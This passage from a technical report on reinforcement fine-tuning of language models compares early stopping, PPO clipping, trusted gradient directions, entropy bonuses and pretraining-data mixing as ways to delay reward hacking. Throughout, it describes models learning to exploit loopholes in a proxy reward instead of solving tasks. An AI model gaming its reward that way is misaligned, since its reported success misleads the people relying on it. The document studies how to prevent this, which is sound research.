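The simplest way to limit how far the model moves is to stop training earlier. The trainer saves copies of the model at intervals, tests them independently of the proxy reward, and keeps the last one before quality falls or reward hacking spreads. This works with any algorithm and needs no new term in the objective. However, if the same training resumes, the model moves toward exploiting the proxy reward again.

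Stopping early gives up whatever the model would still have learned. In the *SimHack* experiments, this loss seems to have been small. The orders chosen with the simulator nearly doubled the time before hacking began, but the accuracy of honest answers, measured before that point, was only 4.7% higher in relative terms. The orders themselves may account for part of that gain. Stopping early could lose most of the benefit of training on a task where progress comes late or the exploit appears before the skill.

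A fixed number of updates is a poor stopping rule because runs with identical settings have different onsets. For the seven recipes at the higher learning rate, predicting the median onset of five runs from five other runs gave an average error of 27%. The simulator's average error on those recipes was 13% (the published average of 11.3% includes the slower recipe, where the error was zero). Watching each run works better, but it requires recognizing the exploit, which the designers of these tasks could do because they had planted it.

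### Does direction matter more than amount?

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that hacking begins when updates turn away from the direction in which the model was learning the task, so limiting the amount of change doesn't address the cause. On this account, a trainer who keeps updates in that direction could let training continue.

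Researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, they found the direction that accounted for most of the total change since the start of training, and compared this direction after 20 updates with the direction after 80. In a run without the loophole, the similarity was around 0.8, where 1 means the direction did not change. In the run where the model exploited the loophole, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and it fell below 0.1 in some layers.

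To test a remedy, they first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the 1, 5 or 10 strongest directions of change. During reinforcement fine-tuning, they kept only the part of each gradient along these directions. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
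| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization favors solutions where small parameter changes barely affect the loss. Both delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, which Deng, Huang and colleagues take as evidence that controlling size is not enough.

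The change in direction by itself is weak evidence about causes. Under ordinary training, the model was already exploiting the loophole by about update 50, so comparing updates 20 and 80 compares the model before and after it started doing so. Any large change in behavior would probably change the dominant direction.

The remedy is a better test, but it also changes how far the model can move. It removes every part of the gradient outside a few directions and multiplies the rest by weights that add up to one, which shortens the gradient. Adam would undo a uniform reduction, but the model would still be unable to move in most directions. Neither of the two rival methods restricts training in this way. Training with the same number of randomly chosen directions would show whether the clean ones are special or whether any restriction this tight delays hacking.

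The protection may also be temporary. Deng, Huang and colleagues report that training with 5 or 10 directions stayed free of hacking until update 200. Two passes take about 190 updates at the batch size in these runs, so the table's last column comes from just before that point. Only the run with a single direction went 400 updates without reaching the high proxy reward that marks hacking.

Ordinary training, stopped when true reward peaked, would have kept a true reward of 0.505. The best result with trusted directions was 0.541, so choosing the direction gained at most 0.036 over early stopping on this task. Both methods need extra information, either a measure of true reward to find the peak or clean examples to find the trusted directions.

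Changing the prompt order in *SimHack* nearly doubled the time to onset at the same learning rate, which supports the broader claim that direction matters. But a trainer can limit the amount of training without knowing which directions are safe. Trusted directions protect the model only if the clean examples cover what it should learn and the exploit lies outside them.

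## What does clipping the probability ratio limit?

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one round of rollouts. The limit resets with each new round, so clipping affects how fast the policy moves but doesn't cap the total distance it moves over a whole run. Stopping early does limit that total distance.

Trainers need a limit of this kind when they make several updates on the same rollouts. After the first update, the current policy is no longer the one that wrote them. To correct for this, the trainer weights each token by the ratio

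ρ = π(token) / π_old(token),

where π is the current policy, π_old is the policy that wrote the rollouts, and both probabilities depend on the text before the token. The ratio starts at 1 and reaches 1.5 when the token has become half again as likely. If training simply maximized the average of ρ·A, where A is the advantage, it could push the ratios as far as it liked. Schulman and colleagues therefore made PPO maximize the average of

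min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer endpoint. With ε at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the advantage is 1 and the ratio is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. At a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The objective uses the smaller one, which is constant here, so the gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.5, the terms are 0.5 and 0.8. The smaller one still depends on the ratio, so the gradient keeps raising the token's probability. With a negative advantage, the gradient is zero below 0.8 but not above 1.2.

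| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Push up | Push up | No push |
| Negative advantage | No push | Push down | Push down |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only after its probability ratio has left the clip range in the direction its advantage pushes it. The gradient is then zero whether the ratio is 1.5 or 5, so the clipped objective does not pull the ratio back, whereas a KL penalty pulls harder as the policy moves further away.

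Schulman and colleagues compared runs with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at ε = 0.2 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74. The policies were tiny networks trained with several passes over each round of data, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

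### How the policy gets past the boundary

Clipping depends on the ratio computed before each step, so a single large step can move a token's ratio from inside the clipping range to well outside it. All tokens also share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can keep changing a token's ratio after clipping has removed that token's own gradient.

Adam adds a further cause. Its average m still contains earlier gradients after the current gradient has vanished, so the parameters keep moving in the old direction. Fontana and colleagues prove this and calculate the size of the effect. Late in training, the k-th step after the gradient disappears is

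(b₁/√b₂)ᵏ

times the last normal step, where b₁ and b₂ are Adam's decay rates. With rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the first such step is 92% of normal size and the fifth about two-thirds. Together, the five steps carry the parameters about as far as four normal ones. The drift can continue until the trainer collects new rollouts.

The calculation assumes that the earlier gradients consistently pointed toward the boundary and that clipping then removes the whole gradient. In a real batch, usually only some tokens lie outside the range. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that each new gradient in reinforcement fine-tuning points in a direction almost unrelated to the average of earlier ones. The overshoot is therefore probably smaller in practice, except where many passes over the same rollouts make the gradients point in similar directions.

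### From 1% to near certainty in 26 rounds

On the prompt with three possible answers, the reference model writes the exploit 1% of the time. Suppose one token determines whether it writes the exploit, and that token's ratio stops at exactly 1.2 in every round. The token's probability is 1.2% after the first round and 1.44% after the second, because the second round's ratio is relative to 1.2%. After n rounds it is 0.01 × 1.2ⁿ, which is 95% at n = 25. The formula would exceed 100% at n = 26.

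| Upper limit on the ratio | Rounds from 1% | Rounds from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 49 | 145 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 76 |
| 1.28 | 19 | 56 |
| 11 | 2 | 6 |

The last row corresponds to the clipping range of 10 used in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. Its lower limit of 1 − 10 = −9 has no effect, since a probability ratio can't be negative.

These figures show how fast clipping would let the token's probability grow if its advantage stayed positive and it kept appearing in rollouts. An exploit with a probability of one in a million hardly ever appears in a rollout, so at first its rarity limits its growth, not clipping.

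If the trainer measured the ratio from the reference model instead, the push toward this token would stop at a probability of 1.2% however long training lasted, which would limit the policy's distance from the reference model. But PPO's clipping range moves with the policy, and 26 rounds are a small part of a long run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 650 rounds (10,400 updates at 16 per round). Clipping also doesn't change the endpoint, since always writing the exploit still earns the most reward.

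Even within a round, the limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole answer can change by much more. If an exploit depends on ten tokens and each becomes 1.2 times as likely, the exploit becomes about 6.2 times as likely.

### When clipping does nothing

If the trainer makes only one update per round, every ratio is 1 when it computes the gradient, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. New rollouts then replace the old ones before the next update, so clipping has no effect and the learning rate, not ε, sets the speed of training. This setup is common. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets both the round size and the update batch size to 128, which gives one update per pass. The Tencent experiments on batch size also made one update per round.

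Fontana and colleagues note that GRPO-style methods converge in this setting and suggest that trainers might drop clipping. The poor unclipped result on the robot tasks is consistent with this, because the trainer reused data in those runs, and clipping matters more as the trainer makes more updates per round.

The ratio can differ from 1 before the first update if different programs compute its two probabilities. As Wolfe explains in *GRPO++*, a guide to GRPO's variants, most training systems generate rollouts with a fast inference engine, often at lower numerical precision, and update the model with separate software. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical. If the trainer takes π_old from the inference engine, some ratios may fall outside the clipping range before any update.

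Smaller mismatches have a similar effect. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one update per round but computed the old and new probabilities with the network in slightly different modes. In 1,057 of 434,000 updates (0.24%), at least one token had a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. This count doesn't measure how often clipping changed the gradient, because that also depends on the sign of the advantage.

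### Why some trainers raise only the upper limit

The upper limit restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its probability rises to 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, since its probability would have to be 1.08. The rare token's ratio also grows about ten times as fast for the same small increase in the token's score, because the log-probability rises by that increase times one minus the token's probability.

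DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, therefore uses a range of 0.8 to 1.28. Its designers had seen entropy collapse under the symmetric range, with the policy putting nearly all its probability on a single next token. Wolfe reports that the higher upper limit prevented this. The designers kept the lower limit at 0.8 because reducing it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. A higher upper limit lets training raise the probability of rare correct answers more quickly, but also that of rare exploits.

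The two limits have opposite effects on entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to language models giving most of the probability to a single token at most positions. In a three-billion-parameter model, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

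A dominant token's probability ratio seldom leaves the clipping range, so clipping mostly affects less likely tokens. The upper limit stops rare tokens from gaining more probability, which keeps probability concentrated and lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy, because it preserves some variety by stopping rare tokens from becoming even less likely. Park and colleagues prove both effects for a simplified policy and small steps. When they trained a network with random initial weights, whose predictions are close to uniform, clipping had neither effect.

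Park and colleagues tested the claim with AdamW by giving a three-billion-parameter model one ordinary update and then making four copies of it. They made the next update under identical conditions, except that the copies used neither limit, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016. With both limits at the usual 0.2, the upper limit therefore had the larger effect, at least in this update.

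They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each limit switched off in turn. The table gives averages over four sets of problems and three runs.

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve but did not change its average accuracy. The results varied a lot between runs, especially without the lower limit, so the difference in the last row is weak evidence.

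Because of these effects, clipping can change more than speed. When several answers earn the same reward, it can influence how the policy divides its probability among them, though it doesn't change which policies earn the highest reward. The learning rate had a comparable influence in the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen.

### Clipping whole answers, or only the weights

Other methods keep the probability ratio but apply the limit to something else. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio per answer:

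( π(answer) / π_old(answer) )^(1/length).

Sequence-level clipping uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. If this mean is above the clipping range when the advantage is positive, or below it when the advantage is negative, the whole answer contributes no gradient.

Because GSPO's ratio is an average over tokens, it can stay close to 1 even when a few tokens change a lot. If 5 tokens in a 500-token answer triple in probability and the rest stay the same, GSPO's ratio is only 1.011, whereas PPO with a limit of 1.2 would have clipped each of those five. This matters because reinforcement fine-tuning seems to change a small share of tokens a lot and the rest very little, as the Qwen Pilot Team found. A GSPO ratio of 1.2 for a 500-token answer means the answer has become about 4 × 10³⁹ times as likely. GSPO therefore needs a far narrower range than PPO, and values of ε from the two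 methods aren't comparable.

CISPO, from MiniMax, multiplies each token's ∇ log π by the advantage and by the clipped ratio, which it treats as a constant. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token whose ratio has reached 3 still contributes to the update, with a weight of 1.2 instead of 3. No token drops out of the update at any ratio, so the policy's movement per round depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

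### Can clipping improve a model without a useful reward?

If clipping favors tokens that are already common, it might change a model's behavior even when the reward is meaningless. In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

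A coin-flip reward can't favor good answers. For every set of flips, the opposite set is equally likely and reverses all the advantages, so without clipping the average gradient is zero. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping breaks this symmetry and amplifies habits the model already has from pretraining. Qwen's habit was reasoning in computer code, which may have helped it on these problems.

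*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, gives two rival explanations. One is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

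*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the other explanation, which is that a stronger model gains more because it writes fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. The paper found that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, but that lower entropy is not enough to improve accuracy. Park and colleagues' results also suggest that entropy is not the whole explanation. Random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but large gains in accuracy appeared mainly in Qwen.

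Mao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on clipping. They took OLMo-2 checkpoints saved at different points before reinforcement fine-tuning and trained them on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one set of 55 runs, no token's ratio left the clipping range in any of the 27,500 updates, so clipping could not have affected the gradient. Five of the 30 runs that used random rewards throughout still gained more than 10 points, and the best rose from 16% to 85.5%. Clipping is therefore not necessary for such gains, though it may have contributed to those in Qwen. Because the problems were new, memorized answers are also unlikely to explain every case.

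In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave identical rollouts and identical random rewards to two versions of the model, one from slightly later in training than the other. When both learned from the later version's rollouts, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The number of rewarded wrong answers was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference, and something in the starting model must also matter.

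The successes are a selected subset of the results. The 30 runs with random rewards gained only about 3.5 points on average. In a separate set of 32 runs from a single starting model, scores changed by more than 10 points in 21 runs, and 18 of those got worse. The random rewards may not have caused all of this change, because the runs also included a small log-ratio term whose average effect need not be zero.

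A large change in behavior, or even in accuracy, therefore doesn't prove strong optimization toward the reward. A control run with random rewards can show how much of the change occurs without selection, but one run isn't enough when results vary this widely.

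## What does an entropy bonus change?

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy to the objective that training maximizes. This raises entropy directly, whereas clipping changes it as a side effect. The bonus keeps the policy's outputs varied, but it doesn't hold the policy near the reference model.

For one prompt, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(y) · log π(y).

Entropy is zero when a single answer has all the probability, and log n when n answers are equally likely. On the prompt with three possible answers, the reference model writes 19% good answers, 1% exploits and 80% failures, so its entropy is 0.316 + 0.046 + 0.179 = 0.54 nats. The maximum for three answers is log 3, or 1.10 nats. Real prompts have too many possible answers to compute this sum, so trainers usually calculate the entropy of the next token at each position and average over positions.

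### A pull toward uniform outputs

With an entropy bonus of weight τ, training maximizes

Σ π(y) · r(y) + τ · H.

The same derivation as for the KL penalty, with τ in place of β and no reference model, gives the endpoint

π(y) = exp( r(y)/τ ) / Z,

where Z is now the sum of exp(r(y)/τ) over all answers. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference model considers every possible text equally likely.

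That difference affects how often the model writes exploits. Suppose each of the three kinds of answer on the example prompt is a single text. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the model gives 72% good answers and 28% exploits, because the reference model rarely wrote the exploit. With an entropy bonus at τ = 0.1, it gives 12% good answers and 88% exploits. Under the bonus, the exploit is exp(0.2/τ) times as likely as the good answer. This ratio is more than 1 for every τ, so a larger bonus brings the two probabilities closer together but can't make the exploit less likely than the good answer.

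### The cost of a large vocabulary

An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward a uniform distribution, which works better in a game with a hundred possible moves than in a language model with a hundred thousand possible tokens. If one choice earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, then with a bonus coefficient of τ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the right choice a probability of 99.6% among 100 options, but only 18% among 100,000. Errors also accumulate over an answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being random, only 0.7% of 500-token answers contain no random tokens.

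Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound that includes this cost. A short argument gives the relevant part. Let L be the maximum answer length, V the vocabulary size and K the number of best answers. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the best answers has the highest possible reward, R*, and an entropy of log K. The endpoint under the bonus, with reward R and entropy H, must do at least as well on the combined objective, so R + τ·H ≥ R* + τ·log K. Since H can't exceed L·log V,

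R* − R ≤ τ · ( L · log V − log K ).

For 500 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and one best answer, the bracketed term is about 5,756. At τ = 0.001, the bound on the lost reward is 5.8, which is too loose to be informative if the maximum reward is 1.

In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were. To address this, Shen calculates the entropy only over the more likely tokens and adjusts the coefficient during training. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, using the best checkpoint of each run.

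| Method | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1 distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| Bonus on the likelier tokens, adjusted | 46.8% | 64.4% |

### Why training usually lowers entropy

Consider a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer. If an update changes the scores by Δz(y), each probability changes by about π(y) times the difference between Δz(y) and its average. Inserting this into the formula for H gives

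ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(y), Δz(y) ),

with the covariance taken over answers that the policy writes. Entropy falls when training raises the scores of answers that were already likely. Under the plain policy gradient, Δz(y) is η · π(y) · A(y), so the advantages determine the direction.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) developed this account from earlier work on the covariance. In a GRPO run on a seven-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was smaller on hard problems, where the model's most likely answers are less often correct.

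On the example prompt, entropy rises at first because failures are the most likely answers and have a negative advantage, which makes the covariance negative (−0.059). Once the policy produces 60% good answers, 10% exploits and 30% failures, the covariance is +0.041, and further training lowers entropy. A pretrained model that already prefers correct answers starts with a positive covariance, so training lowers its entropy from the start.

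Later work supports part of this account. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared 44 pairs of neighboring checkpoints, and the covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42. They calculated the covariance from the actual change in the scores, so the test confirms the first formula but not the link from advantages to scores. Chen and colleagues found that this link can fail when rewards are random. The advantages are then unrelated to probability, so the formula from Cui and colleagues predicts constant entropy, but clipping changed the entropy.

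Researchers also emphasize different tokens when explaining the fall in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, attribute it mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and they could regulate entropy by reweighting those tokens. Park and colleagues attribute it to the suppression of wrong reasoning. Both explanations are consistent with the covariance, because raising the probability of a likely token or lowering that of an unlikely one concentrates the distribution.

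### Does accuracy require a loss of entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy R and entropy H followed the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. At zero entropy the curve reaches b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on accuracy. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of training, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different algorithms gave the same curve.

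The curve describes runs in which nothing controls entropy, and Cui and colleagues say that it may not be universal. Two quantities that both change quickly at first and then level off will often fit a smooth curve, whether or not one causes the other. Jin and colleagues tested the relationship by applying a bonus only while entropy was below its starting level, raising the coefficient when entropy was too low and reducing it otherwise. Entropy dipped and then returned to around its starting level, while accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of the run without a bonus, so the model could improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

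Finding a fixed coefficient that works is hard. In tests by Cui and colleagues, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. However, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and gave better test results. The two projects used different models and data, so a coefficient that works in one may not work in the other.

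Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar problem with a four-billion-parameter search agent. Without a bonus, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. Fixed bonuses either failed to stop the fall or produced incoherent text, which Verma regards as the model exploiting the bonus. According to Verma, fixed bonuses fail because the pressure on entropy varies during training.

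The amount of training data also affects how far entropy falls. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu and colleagues saw entropy fall further when they trained on 32 examples than on 1,000.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

An entropy bonus acts on every token, but Cui and colleagues found that a few tokens contribute far more than average to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. For each token in a batch, they subtracted the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplied the two differences. The product averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

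They designed two methods that act only on such tokens. Clip-Cov randomly picks 0.02% of the batch from the tokens with a high product and removes their gradient. KL-Cov keeps the gradient but adds a KL penalty, measured from the policy that generated the rollouts, on the tokens with the highest products. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of math problems.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
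|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

By the time entropy leveled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Verma also found Clip-Cov more stable than an entropy bonus, with Clip-Cov's entropy still near 0.64 after 750 steps.

### Repeated updates and rounding errors

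In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues at Apple (2026) compared several algorithms on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Entropy fell by nearly 90% during training with GRPO. It fell considerably less with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and makes one update per round. LOOP uses the same advantages as RLOO but makes several updates per round, and it behaved much like GRPO. The repeated updates therefore seem to matter more than GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Jin and colleagues also found that more updates per round amplified the change in entropy. The extra updates raised the training reward but improved average test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

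DAPO and GSPO generally kept more entropy than GRPO, as their clipping rules suggest. But on one task, DAPO's entropy kept collapsing until Petrenko and colleagues changed how the software handled numbers. Many training programs store the model's outputs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding log-probabilities this way makes the calculated probability ratio too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late, and both errors reduce entropy.

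After they removed this rounding and trained in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy rose instead of collapsing. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much the rounding contributed. The average bias also looks small. For a token with a probability of 1%, rounding can shift the ratio by up to about 3% either way, but raises it by only about 0.01% on average.

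Petrenko and colleagues propose two ways to control entropy:

- REPO lowers the advantage of tokens that are likelier than average for their position and raises that of less likely ones. A controller doubles the strength of this correction when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above.
- ADAPO moves the upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32, raising it when entropy is too low and lowering it when entropy is too high.

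REPO outperformed GRPO, and ADAPO outperformed DAPO, on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a test of using software tools. Models trained with REPO also learned a second task better than models trained with GRPO. However, the best AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one, came from plain RLOO in float16 with no entropy control.

The paper also reports that test accuracy correlates with the total entropy accumulated up to each checkpoint. This total grows with every step, and accuracy usually rises too, so the correlation may partly reflect the length of training. The comparisons between algorithms are better evidence.

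### Does higher entropy mean weaker optimization?

Entropy measures how concentrated the policy is, not which answers it favors. The table shows this for several policies on the example prompt.

| Policy | Entropy | KL from the reference model | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.54 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% good, 10% exploit, 30% failure | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Always fails | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
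| Always good | 0 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Half good, half exploit | 0.69 | 2.44 | 0.90 |
| Always exploits | 0 | 4.61 | 1.00 |

The policies with the lowest and highest proxy reward can both have zero entropy. If training moves a model from always writing the good answer to always exploiting the tests, entropy rises until half the answers are exploits and then falls, while the proxy reward rises throughout. During the first half of this change, a trainer who looked only at entropy could mistake the spread of the exploit for healthy exploration.

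In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a training run's entropy was a poor guide to its accuracy. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using six methods. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the smaller and larger models it trained still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy and had the highest average accuracy on the smaller model, while KL-Cov had the highest on the larger one.

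In the larger model's Clip-Cov run, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as answers reached the length limit without giving a result. By then most groups contained only failures, and few tokens met Clip-Cov's criterion, so neither the reward nor the entropy control could help the model recover. This happened long after the 750 steps over which Verma found the method stable.

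Each method had only one run per model size, and some of the test sets were small, so the exact rankings are uncertain and noise could hide a modest benefit of entropy. Still, the GTPO result is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy depends closely on how much entropy remains.

Some of the lost entropy is also uncertainty that training should remove. Yu and colleagues found that failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones, even on the same problems. A policy that fails less often therefore loses entropy without losing any correct method. But training can also reduce real variety. GTPO kept the fewest distinct solution strategies, and its smaller model solved 85.6% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, down from 92.8% before training.

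An entropy bonus can even strengthen optimization toward the proxy reward by helping the policy find high-scoring answers that it would otherwise rarely write. Those answers may be exploits. If a bonus made a rare exploit more common, the exploit would be more likely to appear among the rollouts, as it would with a larger batch, and training could then reinforce it sooner. But a bonus might also keep alternative correct answers available to compete with the exploit, and such competition delayed hacking in Wu and Tang's experiments.

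These entropy experiments show that a policy can improve at either high or low entropy. None of them measured when reward hacking began, so they don't show whether an entropy bonus speeds up or delays the discovery of exploits. Training on Wong's replaceable test function with several values of τ would test this directly.

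## What does mixing in pretraining data hold in place?

Mixing pretraining data into reinforcement fine-tuning preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text, along with skills that depend on it, such as translation and reading comprehension. It does much less to control how the model answers the training prompts, because it affects those answers only through shared parameters, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus act on them directly.

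OpenAI used such a term for InstructGPT, which it built from its 2020 language model GPT-3. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, training maximized

E[ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(x) ],

where E stands for an average. The first average runs over the policy's answers y to the training prompts and contains the reward and the KL penalty. The second runs over texts x from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ is the pretraining coefficient. The reference model was GPT-3 after supervised training on example answers.

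OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. Each update combined gradients from 64 rollouts and about 512 pretraining texts, so about eight of every nine examples were pretraining texts. The whole run used 256,000 rollouts and about two million pretraining texts.

The value 27.8 means little outside OpenAI's code. Summing the log-probabilities of a 1,000-token text gives a number a thousand times as large as averaging them. The pretraining term also gains relative weight when the rewards shrink, as a KL penalty in the loss does, unless the code divides the advantages by their standard deviation.

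### How a second gradient limits forgetting

Apart from a constant, the average of log π(x) over the pretraining text equals the negative of the KL divergence between the distribution of that text and the policy, so it is highest when the policy's predictions match the text. The objective therefore penalizes the policy's distance from the reference model on the training prompts, weighted by β, and its distance from real text everywhere else, weighted by γ.

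Suppose that training starts from a model that predicts ordinary text as well as any model with similar parameters. The gradient of the pretraining term is then zero. If the parameters move a distance Δ in some direction, the prediction error rises by about h·Δ²/2, where h is the curvature in that direction, and the pretraining term pushes back with a strength of γ·h·Δ. If the reward pushes with a constant strength g, the two balance at

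Δ = g / (γ·h).

The parameters move only a hundredth as far in a direction where the curvature is a hundred times greater. They move almost freely in directions that hardly affect the prediction of ordinary text.

InstructGPT didn't start exactly at such a point because supervised training had already changed the model, so the pretraining term could also undo some earlier damage. OpenAI limited that damage by using pretraining text for 10% of the data in the supervised stage.

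### What the mix recovered

OpenAI added the term because PPO had made the model worse at several standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter version with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO without the mix | PPO with the mix |
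|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining data recovered the whole loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and in translation. It helped much less on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. There, GPT-3 scored 27.5, while the policy scored 13.1 without the mix and 15.2 with it. A model that had only supervised training scored 15.8, so most of that loss probably arose before reinforcement fine-tuning.

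Raising the KL penalty did not restore benchmark scores as well as mixing in pretraining data did. OpenAI tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring the KL from the original GPT-3. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, a γ of 20 or more was enough for the scores to recover. The KL penalty was probably less effective because it penalizes only changes on the training prompts, which were mostly customer requests and looked little like these tests.

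The mix also had drawbacks. The reward fell as γ rose, although human ratings hardly changed. Scores also fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular errors, possibly because pretraining text contains common misconceptions as well as useful knowledge. The 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true answers 55% of the time after PPO without the mix but only 30% with it, about the same as GPT-3 at that size. For the largest model, the mix lowered the rate only from 75.5% to 71.2%.

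Mixing in pretraining data also did not prevent forgetting indefinitely. When OpenAI trained the small model for twice as long, the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Later settings and the alignment tax

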